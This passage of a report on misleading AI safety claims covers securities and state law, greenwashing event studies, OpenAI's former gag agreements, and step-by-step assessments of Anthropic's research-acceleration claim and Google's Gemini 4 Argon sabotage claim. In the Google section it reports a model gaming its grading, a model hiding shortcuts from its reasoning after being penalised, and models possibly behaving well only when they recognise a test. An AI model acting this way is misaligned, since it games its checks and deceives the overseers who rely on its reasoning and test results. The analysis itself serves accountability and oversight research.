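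The groups want a court order to stop development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they list five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and of self-improving AI. No defendant had responded when the article was published, the day after the filing.

The lawsuit is a poor test of how courts would treat safetywashing because it relies on the companies' warnings being true. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", along with similar remarks by other executives, and says they "are not wrong". The plaintiffs would have had less to quote from a company that had kept quiet about these dangers.

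### AI that wasn't there

Since 2024 the SEC has brought a series of cases over AI washing. These are some of the best known:

| Company | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to help choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
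| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
| Nate, April 2025 | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | The SEC sued the founder, who had raised over $42 million; prosecutors also charged him |

None of these cases required the SEC to decide how dangerous a model was or whether a safeguard was good enough.

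In a typical fraud case, the SEC or an investor has to prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it mattered to investors, and that the company knew it was wrong or was reckless about it. Knowledge or recklessness is hard to prove if the developer sincerely believed its safety claim.

### What changes when Anthropic sells shares to the public

Fraud law already applied to Anthropic as a private company, as it did to Nate. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public adds a stricter rule. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares sold through such a filing can sue if it contained a materially false statement or left out a fact needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove that the company was careless or meant to mislead them.

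Suppose a company sells 50 million shares at $100 each and says in its filing that no model has ever escaped its test environment. Investors then learn that one had escaped before the sale, and the price falls to $70. Those who still hold the shares could claim up to $30 a share, or $1.5 billion in total. The company could reduce this sum by showing that part of the fall had another cause.

Section 11 covers the filing, not the company's system cards or its executives' interviews. Once the shares trade publicly, investors can also sue over misleading statements made elsewhere if these affected the share price, but they have to prove intent or recklessness. Alphabet and Meta have faced that risk for years.

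Three features of securities law matter especially for safety statements:

- **Opinions can mislead.** In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore be a problem if nobody had tested them.
- A warning can mislead as well. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for warning about security problems in general terms when it already knew of one at its Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't write that a model "could" evade its controls if one already has.
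- **Promises get less protection.** A statutory "safe harbour" shields many of a listed company's forecasts, but it doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering. Specific warnings beside the forecast can still help the company in court.

These rules give a company good reason to describe its risks in full. In their complaint, the nonprofits quote Anthropic's amended filing, in which the company says a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies seldom write like that in product announcements, so the announcements are worth comparing with the filings. If a company calls a safeguard "robust" in an announcement but warns in a filing that it may fail, the filing is probably the better guide.

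### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first law on the list that specifically targets AI safety claims. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law forbids frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

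The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits the ban. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim about a chatbot's effect on children's mental health would normally fall outside this definition. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban but not to the law's fines.

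SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added this exemption while revising the bill and also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Prosecutors could reach $1 million with 400 violations of the older unfair competition law, so SB 53 isn't necessarily the bigger threat. The title page of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the older law, not SB 53.

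SB 53's rules on promises may matter more. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or they can be fined. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims.

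### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act similarly bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, which reduced the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that courts can also order a developer to stop. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

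These state laws may not last in their present form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers, including for giving it false or misleading information. The Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's safety, so authorities would have to rely on the EU's ordinary consumer law to act against a misleading advertisement.

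### Three sentences put to the test

The following sentences are invented, but developers often write similar ones:

1. "Safety is at the heart of everything we build."
2. "We test our models' hacking skills only in isolated environments, with staff watching at all times."
3. "We will not release a model that reaches our critical threshold until stronger safeguards are in place."

| Law | The boast | The factual statement | The promise |
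|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer law | Almost certainly puffery | Deceptive if untrue and important to customers | Deceptive if the developer never meant to keep it |
| Section 11, if the sentence is in the filing | Probably too vague | Liability without proof of intent | Misleading if it hides a known reason to expect failure |
| SB 53 | Probably too vague | Illegal if materially untrue, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Binding on a large developer while it is in the framework |
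| EU AI Act | No rule against it | Illegal if given to the Commission and untrue | The Commission can examine the safeguards themselves |

As in the New York oil case, a vague claim carries less legal risk than a specific one. The boast is safe under every law in the table, but staff records and computer logs could be used to prove the factual statement wrong.

The third sentence is enforceable only in some circumstances. If a large developer puts it in its framework and then releases the model without the safeguards, California can fine the developer. If the chief executive makes the same promise in an interview, SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep it. A developer could also remove the sentence from its framework shortly before release. It would then have to defend the change in public, but not necessarily in court.

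### What environmental law has and AI law lacks

No law in the table restricts vague praise such as "safe AI" or "responsible AI" in the way the EU restricts "eco-friendly".

AI has no equivalent of the FTC's Green Guides, so a developer can't look up how much testing it must do before calling a model "rigorously tested".

The FTC's duty of substantiation applies to AI companies' advertising, but nobody has settled what evidence would be enough for a claim about rare disasters. Unlike Canada's rule on environmental claims, SB 53 does not explicitly require developers to have evidence before they make a claim. Its exemption for reasonable statements may have a similar effect, because a developer with no evidence would find it hard to argue that its statement was reasonable. Developers that redact their published safety documents must also keep the redacted information for five years, so at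 least some of the evidence should still exist when an investigator asks for it.

### Would stricter liability silence developers?

SB 53 could have imposed strict liability, penalizing every materially false statement even if the developer had checked it carefully. The main argument against strict liability is that developers would stop saying anything specific.

Suppose a system card contains 20 factual statements about catastrophic risk, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong despite careful work. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the fine were $1 million per error, the developer would pay $400,000 on average for publishing the statements, but nothing if it replaced all 20 with "we take safety seriously". In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a penalty for selective disclosure similarly leads a well-regarded company to publish nothing.

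Some people think even the existing rule goes too far. One argument in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that companies have a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, because their statements could be judged misleading. The nonprofits' use of executives' warnings probably adds to that worry.

Liability could lead developers to disclose less, but this risk is limited. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, so they can't lawfully replace a system card with a slogan. An average cost of $400,000 is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Section 11 already imposes nearly strict liability on companies that sell shares, and they still publish hundreds of pages, though much of the text is defensive and hard to read.

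A drawback of a good-faith exemption is that a developer can more easily say it believed its model was safe if it avoids tests that might show otherwise. The statement must also be reasonable, which should rule out the worst cases, but courts haven't yet said how much checking is reasonable.

One compromise would apply strict liability only to facts about the developer's own conduct, such as whether a test took place, who ran it and which version they used. A company can get these right by checking its records. Judgements about how dangerous a model is would keep the good-faith exemption, because a careful developer can be wrong about that and the public is better off hearing its honest opinion.

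## What happens when a misleading claim is exposed

No AI developer is known to have paid a fine for a misleading safety claim. Exposure can still cost a company money if investors sell its shares, customers leave or employees quit. Researchers have studied all three reactions to environmental scandals. They can measure investors' reactions most precisely, because share prices respond to news within minutes.

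### How an event study works

A fall in a company's share price on the day of an accusation is weak evidence that the accusation caused it, because the whole market may have fallen that day. In an event study, researchers account for this by using past prices to estimate how strongly the share moves with the market, then predicting its return for the days around the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

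Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and a newspaper accuses the company of greenwashing on a Tuesday.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.0% | −1.8% |
| Wednesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.6% | 0.0% |
| **Total** | **−1.0%** | **−1.2%** | **−3.2%** | **−2.0%** |

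The share price fell by 3.2%, and 1.2 points of that came from movement in the wider market. If the company was worth $10 billion, the remaining 2 points mean the accusation cost its shareholders about $200 million. The measurement window includes Monday because news sometimes leaks early.

A single result like this could easily be chance. If the abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 points a day for unrelated reasons, it will vary by about 2.6 points over three days (1.5 × √3). Averaging 300 independent events reduces that noise to 0.15 points (2.6 ÷ √300), so researchers need many cases to detect a small effect. The method also measures only how much the news surprises investors, so the price may hardly move if they already suspected the company.

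### Lawsuits and accusations

*Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (Sato, Gostlow and colleagues, 2024) studied 108 climate lawsuits against companies listed in the United States and Europe. Returns fell by 0.41% on average after a new lawsuit or an unfavourable ruling. The "Carbon Majors", mainly the world's largest fossil fuel producers, lost 0.57% after a new lawsuit and 1.50% after an unfavourable ruling.

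The working-paper version, *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (2023), found no significant effect of new lawsuits on other companies, and none on any group before 2019. It puts the average cost of an unfavourable decision at $360 million, compared with about $3 million for defending a major case. A few very large companies dominate the $360 million average, and the sample has only 27 company results for unfavourable decisions. Many of the lawsuits concerned emissions or storm damage, not misleading claims.

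Studies give mixed results on whether greenwashing accusations lower a company's share price. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,211 accusations by campaign groups against 286 companies and found an average loss of 0.34% over three days. *Greenwashing* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues) found a loss of 0.63%. But *The financial impact of greenwashing controversies* (2023), by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, found no systematic link between controversies and returns at large European firms. *What drives stock market reactions to greenwashing?* (Dorfleitner, Eckberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 296 accusations against European companies and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero.

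These findings conflict less than they seem to. Dorfleitner's team measured returns over at least 11 trading days, and the returns varied so much that the 11-day average has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a loss of 0.4%. One company's shares also rose by 122%, which lifted the average by 0.4 points, while the median company lost 0.6%.

Dorfleitner and colleagues found larger losses in some groups. After controlling for other factors, the smallest companies did 4.8 points worse than the rest over 11 trading days. Companies accused over compliance did 4.0 points worse than those accused over their operations. Accusations in the general news media also led to larger losses at first, but the difference was no longer significant after 21 trading days.

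Four researchers rated how serious each case was, and their ratings had no detectable relationship with the change in share price. A small market reaction is therefore poor evidence that a claim was harmless.

### What moved DWS's shares

Investors seem to care a lot about whether an authority will act. *Restoring Trust in Sustainable Finance* (Schultz, Senn and van 't Klooster, 2024) studied 90 events at large banks and asset managers, from critical reports and protests to police raids. Reports, protests, complaints and lawsuits had no statistically significant effect. Investigations by financial supervisors cost companies 6.5% of their value on average, and raids cost 5.3%.

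Shares in DWS, a German asset manager that exaggerated its use of ESG factors, barely moved on August 1, 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published the accusations of its former head of sustainability. But later that month investors learned that American and German regulators were investigating, and DWS lost 17.0% of its value over five days. The loss was about $1.37 billion, nearly 30 times the fines it eventually paid in the two countries. Its shares fell another 12.6% after the first raid.

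After DWS's shares first fell, analysts at Citigroup called the sell-off excessive. They doubted that regulators could hold DWS to account "because sustainability requirements are subjective". An investor could easily argue that AI safety requirements are subjective too.

DWS is one of the companies in the sample, so it accounts for part of the large averages for investigations and raids. Only five cases in the data went from an accusation to official action. The publisher, the German campaign group Finanzwende, wants stricter supervision. An investigation also gives investors more reason to believe the accusation, so the fall may not only reflect fear of a penalty. Still, the accusations against DWS were the same on both dates, and a well-informed insider had made them.

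### Volkswagen's neighbours

A scandal can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Rüdiger Bachmann and co-authors estimate that Volkswagen's emissions cheating cost BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart billions of dollars in American sales. The main cause was damage to the reputation that German carmakers shared. Some buyers also gave up on diesel, which added to the losses, while others switched from Volkswagen to another German brand, which reduced them.

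BMW was among the losers, even though its car had generally met the legal limit in the road test that exposed Volkswagen. Mercedes-Benz is a less clear case of an innocent company being hurt, because its parent company agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims over its own diesel emissions.

One of the researchers advises in INSEAD Knowledge that the longer a company has shared a reputation, the more it needs a plan for the fallout. Frontier developers may share one too, because many people know them only as "the AI companies". If so, a careful developer has a selfish reason to want outsiders to check its rivals, and may also have a reason to keep quiet about their faults. But a rival's exposure could instead benefit the careful developer if customers can tell the two apart and switch to it.

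### What customers say and what they buy

Customers seem to notice when a company delivers less than it promised. Ioannis Ioannou, George Kassinis and Giorgos Papagiannakis compared large American companies' goals for greener products with what they delivered. Customers were slightly less satisfied with companies that fell short of their goals. The effect was smaller for companies with a reputation for making good products, so an AI developer with an impressive model might lose less goodwill over a broken safety promise than a developer with a mediocre model.

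Experiments often find that greenwashing lowers people's opinion of a company or their willingness to buy from it. In a 2014 experiment by Gergely Nyilasy, Harsha Gangadharbatla and Angela Paladino, a poor environmental record did more damage to a company that had run green advertisements than to one that had not. But green advertising made people think less of a company with a good record than if it had not advertised at all. This suggests that people partly distrusted green advertising in general, which gives honest companies another reason for greenhushing.

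People who say they would boycott a company may not do it, because a boycott can mean paying more or driving further. *The Elusive Green Consumer* (2019), by Katherine White and co-authors, cites a survey in which 65% of people said they wanted to buy from brands that promote sustainability, but only about 26% did so. People in an experiment have also just read about the deception, whereas ordinary shoppers may never hear of it or may have forgotten it by the time they shop.

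*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) used sales records to study American petrol stations after BP's 2010 oil spill. The spill was one of the worst in history, but in the following month BP stations sold only 4.2% less fuel and their margins fell by only 2.9 cents a gallon.

BP had also spent years promoting itself as "Beyond Petroleum". The earlier advertising softened the fall in prices and may have kept some stations from leaving the brand, even though the contrast with the spill could have made drivers angrier. Barrage and colleagues conclude that a company may have an incentive to advertise itself as green without investing in becoming greener. Customers might react even less to a misleading label that did no visible damage, since the spill was a disaster rather than an exposed claim.

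### An experiment on AI washing

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, ran a similar experiment on claims about using AI. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictional company that said it either used AI or did not. In the scenario, the customer later fell ill, got less coverage than expected, and learned whether AI had actually calculated it. Participants rated the company from 1 (bad) to 7 (good).

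| | Company said it used AI | Company said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| **It used AI** | 2.49 (true) | 2.12 (false) |
| **It did not use AI** | 2.44 (false) | 3.39 (true) |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare each false claim with the same claim made truthfully. Falsely claiming to use AI made almost no difference (2.44 against 2.49), while falsely denying it lowered the rating by 1.27 points. They conclude that hiding AI use does more damage than falsely claiming it, and that people's sense of betrayal explains the difference.

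Reading across the rows leads to the opposite conclusion. A company that doesn't use AI scored 3.39 if it said so and 2.44 if it lied, a loss of 0.95. A company that does use AI lost only 0.37 by denying it. This comparison is more relevant to a company deciding what to say, but it also has a weakness: participants may simply have disliked an insurer that promoted AI.

In the experiment, false claims received a lower average rating overall than true ones (2.28 compared with 2.94). However, it tested claims about the use of AI, not about its safety. Every participant also learned the truth and had a personal reason to be annoyed, and both would seldom be true of chatbot users if a developer skipped a safety test.

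### Better conduct or safer wording

The best evidence that exposure improves conduct comes from the campaign groups' accusations. Brendel and colleagues compared companies accused of misleading climate claims with similar, unaccused companies in the same industry. Over the next two years, the accused companies' direct emissions relative to company size fell by 8% to 9%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the accusations. The result also held among companies that had made no major changes to their assets, so the drop probably didn't come just from selling their dirtiest plants.

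The fall was concentrated in companies whose shareholders included many climate-conscious investors. Accused companies also faced more shareholder proposals on environmental issues. The accusations may therefore have worked mostly by giving influential shareholders a reason to press for change.

There are two reasons for caution. The result concerns emissions intensity, so a company that cut its intensity by 8% while growing by 15% would still emit about 6% more in total (0.92 × 1.15 ≈ 1.06). The earlier version of *The Value of NGO Activism* (2025) also reported that emissions in the companies' supply chains rose as their direct emissions fell, so some of the pollution may have moved to suppliers. The later version focuses on a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, which researchers can measure more reliably.

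Other cases suggest that companies mainly change their words. The British fashion sellers promised to describe their clothes more clearly, TotalEnergies had to remove statements from its website, and the Canadian oil sands group deleted nearly everything from its website. Even in the campaign study, some of the improvements outside climate were new reports or policies. For example, companies accused over waste began to report reductions, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall.

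The same accusation can lead to both responses, because a company can edit a web page in a day but may need years to replace a furnace. Someone who exposes a misleading AI safety claim should therefore check later whether the developer ran the missing test, not just whether it removed the claim.

### Who can put pressure on an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when they made most of their safety claims, so they had no daily share price that could fall. Their private investors could have demanded changes, but outsiders would rarely have known. Alphabet and Meta have listed shares, but the companies are so large that an event study would not detect the effect of most AI scandals. An expected loss of $1 billion is 0.03% of the value of a $3 trillion company.

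Customers may not react much either. A casual user can try another chatbot in a few minutes, but a business that has built its software around one model has to rewrite and retest that software before switching. People harmed by a model they never used aren't customers, so they can't respond by leaving.

Employees have more leverage, because few people can do frontier research and rivals are eager to hire them. They also see things outsiders can't, and the largest exposure of how a developer treated its own critics began with them. Governments can demand records, and the DWS case suggests that investors take an accusation much more seriously once an authority does.

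### OpenAI's departure agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

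This mattered for every safety claim OpenAI made, because the people best placed to contradict one had a strong financial reason to stay silent.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that included such provisions and had his signature on them. The signature doesn't prove he had read them, but it made his explanation harder to accept. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

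In this case OpenAI changed its contracts as well as its wording, without a court order. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Under the old agreements, they might have lost their shares for doing so. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan the following month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the plan. The brief may therefore have made little difference.

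There is no sign that customers or investors punished OpenAI. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users by August 2024, twice as many as the previous November. In October investors valued the company at $157 billion, up from about $86 billion early that year. Both figures might have been higher without the scandal, but OpenAI clearly didn't change the agreements because of falling sales. It also gave up little by changing them, since it said it had never used the provision. Getting a company to delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of what exposure can achieve.

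In June 2024, after the agreements changed, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns about risk, including in public. In July the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. No penalty is publicly known. By the summer of 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company in its index that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

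California's SB 53 later turned part of what the employees wanted into law. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop staff who manage the most serious risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law doesn't give the same protection to employees who go to journalists, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's agreements.

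## Two AI safety claims judged step by step

Two recent claims make good test cases because each developer also published something that made itself look worse. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its own research but had not yet doubled the pace. In October, Google wrote that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests. Both claims go through the same eight steps: type, wording, omissions, conduct, baseline, assessor, ratings and legal exposure. Some steps appear out of order because the answer to one often depends on the answer to another.

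### Anthropic's claim as it looked in August

If a company's models help build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's help is a plausible cause.

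The claim comes from Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published on August 14. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production software, and that research was significantly faster as a result. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes Anthropic's qualification of the speedup: "but not yet by a factor of 2."

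The wording passes most of the four questions. The claim concerns Anthropic's own research with the models it had in mid-July, and a factor of two or more would prove it false. It is weakest on measurement, because only Anthropic had the data. In August, a coder would have marked *uncheckable* as "likely" with high confidence, and *omission* and *false* as "unknown".

Anthropic's conduct counted somewhat in its favour. It used the report to reveal an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also published the report about six months after the previous one, roughly as promised. In May, METR had complained that the February report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration, and Anthropic at least addressed the subject in the new report.

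### The sentence missing from the public version

METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

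The answer for *omission* therefore changes from "unknown" to "yes", with high confidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so it presumably accepted that these passages would be published.

The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic's best guess was lower still. But many readers would take "not yet" to mean that the company was some distance from the line. Security is a weak excuse for the omission, because admitting doubt doesn't show a rival how to go faster. The disclosure formula would have missed the problem, since it counts whole items and Anthropic had published this one.

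### Twice as fast as what?

To estimate the acceleration, METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks before and after October 2025. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, as Bot Mutiny notes. The benchmarks alone can't show whether the true figure is above or below two.

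The answer also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold compares today's pace with an earlier one, but Benzinga describes the August claim as a comparison with research done without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which is METR's rough guess for October. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be making research only 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "we have met the threshold" could therefore both be true of the same company at the same time. The difference in baselines doesn't excuse the missing sentence, because Anthropic's private doubt was about the overall factor.

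Some much larger figures measure how fast individual staff work or how much code they produce. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day, and calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

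The dates also differ, because METR's estimate describes October and Anthropic's claim describes July. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Part of the difference between Anthropic's claim and METR's finding may therefore be real change over the autumn.

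### What METR could and couldn't show

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This criticizes how Anthropic described its position, which is milder than saying the claim was false.

METR was well placed to judge because its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, under terms close to an employee's, and held about fifteen interviews. But they worked from records and did not try the unreleased models themselves, and they disagreed somewhat about the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as something they set out to find.

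But Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, though he said many of its conclusions matched his own. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can examine some of the evidence that progress has sped up, so moderate confidence in that claim is reasonable. Confidence that AI is responsible for most of the current pace has to be lower, because Cotra notes that METR's reasons for that conclusion are redacted. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but her opinion isn't an independent check. She works at METR, though not on this project, and hadn't seen the unredacted assessment.

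### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic changed its description several times in three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November | First amendment to its share filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
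| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the last two entries can both be true, although they look contradictory. The system card is about one model, whereas Anthropic based the November 10 decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

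For the same reason, the November statement doesn't prove the August one false. It does show how little a reader could learn from the August sentence. The threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed, so "not yet" didn't establish whether the company had met it.

The ratings don't help us judge this claim. The latest AI Safety Index came out a month before the report. A good grade might make a company slightly more believable, but it can't show whether Anthropic was right about a factor of two.

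Legal exposure also looks small, though no court has tested a claim like this. California's SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic could point to a private estimate below two. The stricter liability for share sales covers Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its amendments, but not the August report. That liability may have encouraged Anthropic to be more exact in November, but METR had also just published its findings, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

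### Google's claim about sabotage

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. They also disclose that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, and that the model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them.

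The sabotage claim is worded well. It covers one model and one kind of test, and a single act of sabotage would have made it false. It raises no problem on the coding sheet if readers take it as a test result, but many will take it as proof that Argon is safe to trust, which makes it a likely case of *unproven means*.

The value of the result depends on the baseline. If a model sabotages nothing in 300 independent tests (an invented number), its true sabotage rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300), and a widely used model has far more than 300 opportunities for sabotage. It also matters whether any other model has failed the same tests. And a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test, much as Volkswagen's cars did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem in the part about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

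The training mistake is another reason for caution. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the model's reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The sabotage result is therefore much stronger if the testers checked what Argon did than if they relied on what it wrote.

Google's tests seem to have had less outside checking than Anthropic's. Google includes separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none in its assessments of loss-of-control thresholds or research acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and there is no known equivalent at Google. It seems right to have moderate confidence that the tests went as Google describes, but low confidence about what a tougher outside test would find.

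In the full report, Google writes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although it is automating some parts of the work. Anthropic called its research "significantly" faster when it estimated a speedup of just under two times. Two companies can mean very different amounts by "significant", so a reader should look for Google's number before concluding that Google is further from the danger than Anthropic.

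Google's record on publishing is mixed. In 2025 it released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert called that report "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The Argon report is far more detailed, which improves disclosure but is not evidence about the model.

The ratings are also too old to help with this claim. Google's legal risk looks low, since anyone suing would probably have to show that Google described the tests inaccurately.

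### What an unflattering disclosure proves

Companies have little reason to admit to mistakes they didn't make, so readers can be highly confident that Google made the one it admitted. The admission also shows that someone at Google looked for the problem, measured it and got permission to publish.

It is much weaker evidence that the company has left out nothing worse. All 22 pollutants that the railroad published were unflattering, yet the five it left out caused almost half the damage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for voluntarily revealing alarming things in August, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." The missing sentence about the factor of two was probably not the worst thing Anthropic knew, but its omission meant that an unusually candid document was still incomplete.

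An admission is also more convincing when it works against the company's interest, for example by delaying a launch or triggering a new duty. Dragan and Popa use the training mistake to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, so the admission supports a policy that Google wanted to defend anyway. Anthropic's November statement is closer to meeting this standard, because it concerns a threshold in the company's own framework. But investors may see faster progress as good news, so even that statement wasn't purely against Anthropic's interest.

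### The verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI was making its research significantly faster | Supported | High |
| Anthropic: "not yet by a factor of 2" | Misleading | Moderate |
| Google: Argon did not sabotage monitoring in its tests | Partly supported | Moderate |
| The impression that Argon would not do so in real use | Uncheckable | High |

Anthropic's claim as a whole is partly supported. It is misleading because it left out the doubt, though the number may be right and there may have been no intent to deceive. Google's claim is also partly supported, because the result is specific and plausible but comes mainly from Google.

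For Anthropic, the outside assessor and the search for omissions mattered most, and neither would have been enough alone. Without METR, the verdict on the factor of two would have been "uncheckable". The baseline step showed how two statements that sounded opposite could both be defensible. For Google, the baseline step mattered most, and the company's own admission made the finding clearer. In both cases, checking the wording established what would count as a failure.

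Looking at conduct added only background. Sorting the claims by type mostly named problems that other steps had found. The legal step changed neither verdict, and the ratings added nothing.

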